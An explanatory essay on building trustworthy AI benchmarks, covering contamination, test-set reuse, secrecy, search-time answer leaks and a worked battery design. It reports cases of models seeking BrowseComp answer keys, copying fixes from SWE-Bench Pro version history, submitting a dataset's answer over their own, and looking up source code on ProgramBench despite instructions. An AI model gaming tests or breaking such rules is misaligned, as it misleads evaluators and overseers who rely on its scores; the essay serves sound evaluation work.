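The random sample in step 2 matters because a review of failures can find only the faults that lower models' scores. It will miss tests that are too lenient, like those in SWE-Bench Pro, so its corrections nearly always raise scores. If reviewers find no faults in 100 randomly chosen passes, the evaluator can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of the passed items are faulty.

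Reviewing only one model's failures also favors that model. Suppose two equally good models each lose credit unfairly on 40 of 1,000 items, and 25 of those items are the same for both. An evaluator who checks only the first model's failures will restore credit for 40 items to the first model but only 25 to the second, which gives the first a false lead of 1.5 points. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used only o3's failures. That was enough to show that the benchmark had serious faults, but a corrected ranking would have needed a wider review.

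AI auditors can reduce the work. Six reviews of each of 138 items come to 828, and few evaluators could review a whole benchmark that thoroughly. When Wang and colleagues removed the items their agent had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise doesn't prove that the agent was right, because removing sound items that models often fail would also raise scores. As stronger evidence, reviewers checked 25 major faults that the agent had reported in SWE-bench Verified after reading records of models' attempts, and fully agreed with 92% of them.

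An evaluator who borrows items from an existing benchmark may find that someone has already reviewed it. Epoch AI began publishing such audits in October under the name Benchmark Reviews (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The essay *every benchmark is broken* proposes maintaining released benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report a fault or submit a fix, and rerunning models only on the items that changed. The essay acknowledges that this openness conflicts with keeping a test private.

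## Does keeping the test set secret keep scores honest?

Publishing a benchmark so that outsiders can fix its errors also lets developers train on its answers. Evaluators who keep their tests secret worry about recall, where a model repeats answers it saw in training. They also worry about reuse, where a developer tests many versions of a model on the same hidden items and uses the scores alone to fit the model to them. Evaluators who prefer openness reply that secrecy also hides a test's mistakes.

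### Models that recite the answers

As part of its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested whether models could recall the benchmark's items. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each item. GPT-5 had the item's description, tests and original fix, and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much the three models recalled, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

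All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for some items. Given only an item's ID, Gemini returned the corrected line of code and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This kind of memory helped GPT-5.2 pass some of the items with unfair tests. In one item about Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the description doesn't. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added around Django 4.1, then used it.

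The problem also affects benchmarks outside code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training. Across 20 benchmarks, some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit cut some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. Zero credit is a harsh correction, since a model might have solved some of the items anyway, but it shows how much of a score could depend on recall.

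### How many copies does it take?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, including the worked solutions to its 5,000 problems.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they report. The models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics they could use elsewhere.

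The figure of 100 copies doesn't transfer directly to today's leading models. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and the largest model in the experiment, with 344 million parameters, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about one part in 70,000. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect in the experiment, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Today's leading models are larger and also train on more text, so these two differences would have opposite effects.

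The small models also couldn't solve MATH problems without help, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a partial memory helps a capable model such as GPT-5.2, which needed only the name of one parameter.

Finding test items in the training data doesn't prove that they raised the score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, measured how much of each benchmark shared eight-token sequences with the training data. On PiQA and HellaSwag, two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, both the overlap and the estimated gain in score were high. On Natural Questions, a factual benchmark, the overlap was 52% but had almost no effect on the score.

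A better test is to compare scores on old items with scores on new ones of the same kind. In an early example from 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of word problems, to match GSM8K. VeRA automates the method with computed variants.

### Fitting a test through its scores

A developer can still learn about hidden answers through scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model is no longer independent of the test.

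Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme version that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the organizer reports the score of every submission. A competitor can then do this:

1. Submit 100 sets of random answers. Their scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%. There will be about 50 of them, and they will average about 51.3%.
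3. For each question, submit whichever answer most of those sets gave.

The final submission should score about 57%. For each question, the kept sets contain on average 1.3 more right answers than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority answer is right about 57% of the time. With 400 random submissions, the score would be about 64%. On new questions, the score would still be 50%.

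The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so it doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many questions.

Honest work can have a similar effect, even when it looks like good practice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an imaginary analyst has 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label. The data are pure noise, so no method can predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The analyst uses half the examples for training and half as a holdout, and keeps only measurements that seem to predict the label in both halves. A classifier built from 500 of those measurements scored over 63% on the holdout, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose them.

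A developer of language models is more likely to test several versions of a model and report the best score. If 20 equally good versions each have a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 items, the best score will be about 3 percentage points too high on average. In practice the inflation would usually be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail the same items.

Both 2015 papers propose revealing less information with each score. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a competitor can't tell which of many random submissions did slightly better. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 400 doubles the false gain under ordinary scoring but raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error by only about 9%.

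Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment with pure noise, it kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

### Why rankings often survive reuse

Reuse has done much less damage than these examples suggest. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, uses one part of each hidden test set for a public ranking during the competition and another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

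In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11% to 14% for ImageNet and by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10, but models that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new photographs largely explain the drops.

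Blum and Hardt suggest that developers often behave as if the Ladder were in place. If they use the test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the last one, they learn little from the other scores. Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case false gain shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. A random guess at one of ImageNet's many labels is nearly always wrong, so a developer learns less from its score than from the score of a guess at a yes-or-no question.

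Moritz Hardt, who worked on both 2015 papers, has written a new book on benchmarks, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In a preview essay, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models but that their absolute scores should not be trusted. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

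Hardt doesn't expect rankings of language models to be as reliable as ImageNet's. Every ImageNet competitor trained on the same photographs, but each language-model developer collects its own text from the web, and nobody outside knows how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it, in Hardt's words, "crammed better for the test". The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this with evidence that model rankings on two related mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike after each model had the same kind of preparation.

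A battery of tests also gives developers more than one score to learn from. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a benchmark reports many criteria, the number of items needed for safe reuse can again grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed this weakness, but it is still unknown how often ordinary development exploits it. Separate scores for each kind of item and difficulty level help readers, but an evaluator should be reluctant to give a developer all of them for every trial version.

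### What outsiders can do with an open test

The strongest argument for making a test public is that outsiders can find its mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that experts rechecked public physics benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues found an error in a widely used open-source grading program, which gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They could find it because they had both the solutions and the program's code. If the test and grader had been private, outsiders would have mistaken the effect of the same error for weaker models.

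Publishing a test set doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. But far fewer people could have checked FrontierMath, where 42% of the problems needed correction or removal.

Outsiders also want item-level data, which means the text of each item, each model's response and the score that response received. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an average score alone doesn't show why it changed. If average scores on an exam rise from year to year, models may have become more capable, or the questions may have leaked. With item-level data, a researcher can see whether all the questions became easier together or a few suddenly became much easier than the rest, as they would after a leak. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of this data, called OpenEval.

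An evaluator can publish part of this and still keep the items secret. A table showing which models solved each item, without the item's text, is enough to find items that strong models fail and weak ones pass, but not to find out why.

A table showing how a model was marked on each question can leak hidden answers. On a yes-or-no question, one mark reveals the correct answer to anyone who knows what the model answered. If the answer is a long formula, a mark of "wrong" reveals almost nothing. Evaluators can therefore publish marks more freely for questions with many possible answers.

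### Secrecy and saturation

The most direct comparison of public and private benchmarks seems to support making test data public. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 properties of 60 language-model benchmarks and examined which were associated with saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. Those written by experts took longer to saturate, but hiding the test data made no measurable difference.

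They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate it as if a test of n items had only √n items. The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the whole gap, and close to 0 when the gap is large. They count a benchmark as saturated when its index is 0.7 or above.

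This index can't detect inflated scores. The table applies it to a made-up benchmark of 1,000 items and five equally capable models, some of which have trained on the answers.

| Models that trained on the answers | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 60% | 0.97 |
| One | 90% | 60% | below 0.001 |
| All five | 92% | 90% | 0.93 |

When one model cheats, its score stands out, so the benchmark looks less saturated. The index barely changes when all five cheat, even though every score is about 30 points too high. A private test could therefore prevent all of this inflation without affecting saturation. Models that learn to solve the items without cheating will saturate a private test too, as they did with FrontierMath Tier 4.

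The finding about secrecy is also weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of about two. Two or more would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so Akhtar and colleagues' results can't rule out a benefit of that size.

The evidence that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation is somewhat better but still uncertain. They were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, have lasted a long time. But crowdworker-written benchmarks were older on average, and age was one of the two properties most consistently linked with saturation. The other was a small test set, though that link is partly built into the saturation index, because a smaller test has a larger standard error, which raises the index even if the scores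 are identical.

### Private from whom?

A benchmark described as private may still be visible to one of the companies it ranks. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.

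OpenAI had access to 250 of the FrontierMath problems. They were hidden from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, since Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but anyone who compared an OpenAI model with a competitor's had to trust that OpenAI hadn't used its access.

The holdout only slightly reduces the need for trust. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 250 problems that its developer has seen in full. Because the holdout has only 50 problems, the two scores must differ by about 15 points for the gap to equal two standard errors. If access raised the model's score by ten points, the difference would probably go unnoticed. A developer can also benefit from questions without solutions, by paying mathematicians to solve them or to write similar problems for training.

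Whenever evaluators test a model on its developer's servers, they send the developer every question. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator usually can't check. NIST avoids this by having developers submit their models to a closed environment. For any private test, the evaluator should name who can see the questions, who can see the answers, and who paid for the work.

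### Ways to hide a test, and what each one stops

Designers can choose which parts of a test to hide, from whom, and for how long. The easiest protection to add is a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters placed in every benchmark file. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of those files.

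| Design | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Accidental training, if the developer filters for it | Copies without the string, and developers who ignore it |
| Encrypted or password-protected files | Programs that collect web pages for training | Someone posting a readable copy |
| Public questions with hidden answers | Training on the evaluator's key | Developers solving the questions themselves, or learning from repeated scores |
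| Public and private parts | Inflated private scores from training on public items | Learning from repeated scores on the private part |
| Sealed reserve | Learning from scores, until the first use | Leaks from the people who wrote or reviewed the items |
| Renewal with new items | Recall of items that have leaked | Changes in difficulty between versions |
| Release after retirement | Errors that stay hidden permanently | Errors in scores published before the release |

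OpenAI recommends canary strings and password protection for published benchmarks. Neither would have protected SWE-bench, because its items came from public code, and the fixes were already online without canary strings before the benchmark existed.

If a benchmark has a public part and a private part, developers can practice on the public items and outsiders can check them for errors. A much higher score on the public part then suggests that the model is recalling answers, but only if the two parts are equally hard. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following an old test's procedure and still had trouble matching its difficulty. A designer should therefore write all the items first and then divide them at random between the two parts.

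A sealed reserve is a set of items that no model has attempted. Each time the evaluator uses it, developers can learn something from the result, so it works best as an occasional check on whether the regular private scores are still accurate. A small reserve, like FrontierMath's holdout, can detect only large differences.

An evaluator can replace items before they become familiar. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets. Competitions are another source of new items, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), because independent teams all attempt a new task during the same limited period. In forecasting benchmarks, new questions replace old ones as events settle the old ones. To compare scores across versions, the evaluator has to keep some items in common or rerun older models on the new ones.

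Releasing retired test items lets outsiders check them for errors. The evaluator should publish every model's responses along with the questions and the answer key. If someone finds a wrong answer in the key, anyone can rescore the saved responses and correct the old ranking, even for models that are no longer available to test.

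## Keeping the answers away from the model while it works

A model that has never trained on a benchmark can still come across the answers in its *context*, which is everything it can read during the test. Answers can get there through the prompt, a web search, a file in the workspace, a reply from the grader, or notes the model kept from an earlier run.

The prompt is the easiest place to check for leaked answers. Evaluators often include a few worked examples to show the format they want, and an example taken from the test set gives away its own answer. An item can also give away the answer to another item in the same prompt. For example, "In what year did Marguerite Perey discover francium?" answers "Who discovered francium?" Evaluators can prevent both problems by writing examples that aren't in the test set and starting a new conversation for every item.

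### Web search

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents find the test they are taking. They ran three agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, and logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In one run, the agent worked out an answer, compared it with the one in the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer.

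The contaminated questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. These questions make up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the drop would lower the overall score by about half a percentage point at most.

Other websites leak answers too. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Copies and discussions of the questions may explain the difference, although the filter would also have removed legitimate new sources. GPQA scores hardly changed across settings. The official copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require registration, but other users had reposted the questions openly, sometimes after removing the canary string.

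A page can contain the right answer without being a leak. Any encyclopedia article on francium names Perey, and search is meant to find such articles. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ran a web search for each of 513 MMLU questions. The results contained the text of the correct answer for 25.3% of the questions, but they contained both the answer and a substantial part of the question for only 13.8%.

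In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of exposure: links to pages about the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They followed Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent through six sets of medical questions and used a language model to judge whether each page gave the answer. On a set that people had also labeled, the model found 83% of the real cases, with no false positives.

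| Benchmark | Questions | Agent saw the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

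Search raised the MedXpertQA score by 12 points, but the agent saw the answer to fewer than 1% of the questions, so most of that gain must have come from ordinary research.

Only pages that contained the answer reliably helped the agent. On MedMCQA, it scored 95% on questions whose answers it saw, 84% on those where it saw only links to pages about the benchmark, and 62% on those where it found the question without the answer. The last figure may be so low because hard questions lead to longer searches. If the agent would have solved 84% of the first group without seeing the answers, the leaks account for about 2.5 points of its 15-point gain from search.

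Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where no link to a benchmark page came up. But the agent saw the answers to only three questions, so seeing the answers added no more than 2 points, unless the detector missed some cases.

### Why small leaks matter on hard items

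How much a leak raises the score depends on how many of the items the model could have solved anyway. If a share ℓ of the answers leak and the model would solve a share s of the items without help, the leaks can raise its score by about

ℓ(1 − s).

Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with search, a gain of 2 points. The formula gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8 points.

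Suppose only 3% of the answers leak. A model that could solve 97% of the items gains about 0.1 points, but one that could solve only 10% gains 2.7 points, more than a quarter of the score it would get without the leak. That gain is larger than the 2.2 points by which, as Han and colleagues note, OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. A leak does more damage when the item carries extra weight. In the earlier example, where ten hard items carried half of the total, one leaked answer could add 5 points.

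### BrowseComp: eleven flagged runs

BrowseComp's questions require a live or simulated web, so an evaluator can't protect them by turning search off. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 86.81% for a multi-agent version. In March it ran an improved detector over the records and flagged 11 runs that had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 problems (*System Card*, 2026). Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score fell to 86.57%.

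The model sought out the answer key on two of the benchmark's 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. This has little effect on the average score, but an evaluator can't assume that every leak comes from a search engine happening to return the answer.

The reruns show that a flag is weak evidence about the model's ability. If Anthropic had marked all 11 runs wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points, but with the reruns it fell by only 0.24. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. That drop happens to be 0.24 points too, but only the multi-agent correction tests whether the model could have solved the problems without the leak.

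Anthropic also found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam that its first detector had missed, and lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%. An evaluator who keeps complete records can correct a published score when a better detector becomes available.

### Files and version history

A software project's version history records every change its developers have made, often including the fix that a benchmark item asks for. A model that reads the fix there doesn't need to work it out.

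SWE-Bench Pro left the repository's full history in the model's workspace. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 used this history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most models did not. A leak that only some models use distorts a ranking more than one that helps every model equally.

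Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve. After the switch, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Copied solutions can't explain the whole change, because DeepSWE has different tasks and many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

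Evaluators can close this route without dropping the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing all history after the date of the original bug report and cutting off network access. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the agent sees no usable history and can't reach GitHub, and the grader restores the history only for the final check. The center warns that the official copies may still have the flaw, and that stronger models may find ways around its own fixes. Two scores labeled "SWE-Bench Pro" may therefore come from tests with different protections.

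### Feedback from the grader and memory between runs

A grader that gives verdicts during the test can gradually reveal the answer. On a four-option question with three attempts, a model that guesses at random without repeating an option will find the right answer 75% of the time. For code, an error message that names the failed test can reveal what the hidden tests require. The model can still be allowed to run tests it wrote itself.

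Some agents also keep notes between sessions. If an evaluator runs the same item three times and the agent can read its earlier notes, the second and third results are not independent of the first. The problem is worse if the notes include the grader's verdicts, because the agent can then rule out answers already marked wrong.

There is little evidence on memory, but a search agent can leave traces even when the evaluator deletes its notes. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a forum thread, quotes a description of shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent web pages. A later agent could find an earlier agent's queries on these pages, which could show the clues it had followed even if they didn't contain the answer.

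### A protective design

The following steps address these routes in order. The first four keep answers out, and the last two catch what gets through.

1. Keep the key and grader outside the model's environment, and start grading only after the answer is final.
2. Remove version history, caches and leftover files. Start every run from a fresh copy with no saved notes.
3. Replace the live web with a frozen copy, or block pages known to contain the answers.
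4. Return no verdicts on individual items during the test.
5. Save the full record of each run and review it for leaks.
6. Run flagged items again with the leak removed.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, show how much work the first two steps can involve. They give an agent a finished program and its documentation and ask it to write source code for a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks come from public projects, including the database SQLite. The grader compares the two programs on tests the agent never sees.

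At first, Yang and colleagues built the original program in the agent's workspace and then deleted the source code, but caches and build files that revealed the code kept surviving the cleanup. They now build the program in one container, an isolated software environment, and copy only the finished program, its documentation and any necessary test files into another. They replace the version history with a single anonymous entry and set the program's permissions so the agent can run it but not read its contents. Before grading, they delete any copies of the original program so the agent can't submit one as its own work.

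Even a careful procedure like this needs testing. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a 50-task version. Before accepting each task, its makers check the stripped environment for leaks and have other agents try to exploit the task.

The grader also needs protection while it runs. Some Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks require running the agent's program during grading. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the grader treats that program as an untrusted user and runs it in a separate process, which makes it harder for the program to tamper with the score.

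### A frozen web or a block list

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents. The collection has 100,195 web pages for 830 questions, according to *CORE* (2026), and combines pages that support the answers with others chosen to mislead a search. Every agent searches the same pages, whether it is tested in March or December.

*CORE* also uses a November 1, 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, with about 6.1 million articles. This copy is older than BrowseComp, which came out in 2025, so it can't contain the benchmark's questions or discussions of them.

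Freezing a collection doesn't remove leaks already in it, and neither does limiting search to reputable sources. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues gave it, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Before using a frozen collection, designers should therefore search it for the text of every item.

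A block list keeps the rest of the web available but works only on pages that somebody has identified. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, blocked web addresses that led to the answers or to models trained on them. Because the list might have been incomplete, a language model then audited all 60 runs. Han and colleagues likewise recommend using several filters, since each one will miss something.

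### Reviewing the records

A program can do the first check by searching the retrieved pages for passages that also appear in the question or answer. *Agent2World* (2025), which tests agents that write simulations as code, compared everything the search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions for two of its benchmarks. It found no shared sequence of ten words or symbols in any of the 50 cases. This is good evidence against direct copying, but exact matching would miss a solution with different variable names.

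A reviewer also has to decide which uses of the web are legitimate. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the agent can use the internet, and a language model reviews the full record of every attempt that passes the tests. It is instructed to judge "what the agent obtained, not where it connected". The agent may read a library's documentation, and it may work out the solution itself after searching for it and failing to find it. It may not copy the reference solution, even if it rewrites it in its own words. Artificial Analysis gives flagged attempts a score of zero.

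A similar rule worked less well when Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges from three model families reviewed each record. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on between 40% and 57% of tasks.

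Some of the judges' disagreements were reasonable. In one run, Sonnet read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably police web use after the fact, so they blocked web access.

When the evaluator wants to measure ability, rerunning a flagged attempt is more useful than scoring it zero, and it does less harm if the flag was a false alarm. The evaluator should rerun every flagged attempt, including failures, because a leaked answer can also mislead the model. Wang and colleagues saw this when a website listed a question's options in a different order, so the letter it gave as the answer matched the wrong option. The agent sometimes copied the letter at first and corrected itself only later.

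Readers also need to know what the review found. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should be published with an audit trail, including its leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

### Does closing the web make the test unrealistic?

People use AI systems with the live web, and finding an existing solution is often the best way to do a job. A company that needed SQLite would want its agent to download it, not spend six hours writing a replacement. *CAFE* (2026) says that live search on BrowseComp reflects realistic browsing, but its changing results make comparisons harder to control and repeat.

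A frozen collection also makes the search less realistic. BrowseComp-Plus has about 120 pages per question, so success there may not carry over to the whole web. Larger collections reduce the problem. *CORE* reports a version that searches a collection of about 553 million documents, assembled independently of the benchmark, for answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions.

But web access can make a benchmark's result misleading even as it makes the conditions more realistic. Someone with a new medical question won't find it online with its answer, so points a model earned by finding the MedQA answer key don't predict how well it would help that person. The same applies to ProgramBench, which uses existing programs to test whether an agent could write one that doesn't exist yet.

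Whether to block web access should depend on how clearly reviewers can recognize a leak. If the answer key is a specific file or number, as in Terminal-Bench, an evaluator can allow web access and review the records. To check how well reviewers agree, two of them could first label the same 50 records separately. If they often disagree about what counts as cheating, as ProgramBench's judges did, blocking web access is safer.

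Live forecasts are an exception, because the model needs current news and the outcome can't leak yet. Backtests are not.

An evaluator who wants both control and realism can rank models on a frozen collection of web pages and also run a smaller test on the live web. The evaluator should report the live score separately, with the test date and the number of flagged runs, because the web may have changed a month later.

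## A worked design for one battery

The imaginary battery below combines decisions about which items to include, how much the hard ones should count and what to keep secret. Its sizes, cut-offs and results are made up, except for figures from a named source.

### Purpose, items and difficulty

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are running a test, then exactly what it should measure, before looking for items. In this example, the evaluator wants to help research organizations choose between leading AI systems. The battery measures how often a system is right on questions with definite answers, and how well it judges its own uncertainty when it can't check its answers. The battery leaves out writing quality, images, languages other than English and projects that take days. The published results should list these exclusions.

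The battery has 800 items, 200 from each family. To sort the mathematics, code and factual items by difficulty, the evaluator runs a pilot in which eight open models attempt each item three times. An item is easy if they succeed in at least 18 of the 24 attempts, hard if they succeed in six or fewer, and medium otherwise. The evaluator runs these models on its own machines, so no developer receives the questions. It leaves the eight models out of the final ranking.

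Forecasts need a different rule, because the evaluator has to set their difficulty before the outcome is known. The battery uses the crowd's probability on a forecasting site when the question opens. A question is hard if that probability is between 30% and 70%, easy if it is below 10% or above 90%, and medium otherwise.

Each family has 60 easy, 60 medium and 80 hard items. A plain average counts every item equally, so the hard items get 40% of the weight.

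Language models could write many of the items, but some models make far more mistakes than others. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 items in fields such as medicine and computer science, then filtered out those that were ambiguous, had a wrong key or broke the rules. The filter removed 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's items and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. The remaining items from the more error-prone models also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). But this correlation is based on only six item-writing models, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in five.

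### Public, private and sealed items

| Part | Items per family | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 80 | Practice for developers and error-checking by outsiders; doesn't count toward the score |
| Private | 120 | 480 | The ranking |
| Sealed | 60 | 240 | A yearly check on the private scores |

The evaluator divides each difficulty band at random, so all three parts have the same mix of difficulty. Forecasting questions can't be stored in the sealed reserve, because events would settle them before it was opened. The evaluator instead leaves their 60 places empty and fills them with new questions when the reserve is opened. The 120 private forecasting questions change every round, and the 20 public ones come from a round that events have already settled.

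To judge whether 120 items are enough, the evaluator can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models that took the same test was about

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is a model's accuracy and n is the number of items. At 60% accuracy on 120 items this is 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points in one family would be inconclusive after a single run. Bringing that down to five points would take 384 private items per family.

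### Objective checks first, a judge second

Zheng and colleagues graded responses in a fixed order that suits a mixed battery:

1. Compare multiple-choice answers with the key exactly.
2. Use numeric or symbolic matching for short answers where it applies.
3. For the remaining open-ended answers, have a language model grade the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria.
4. Leave out items that are badly posed or that none of these methods can settle.

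About 22% of the responses to the items they kept needed the third step.

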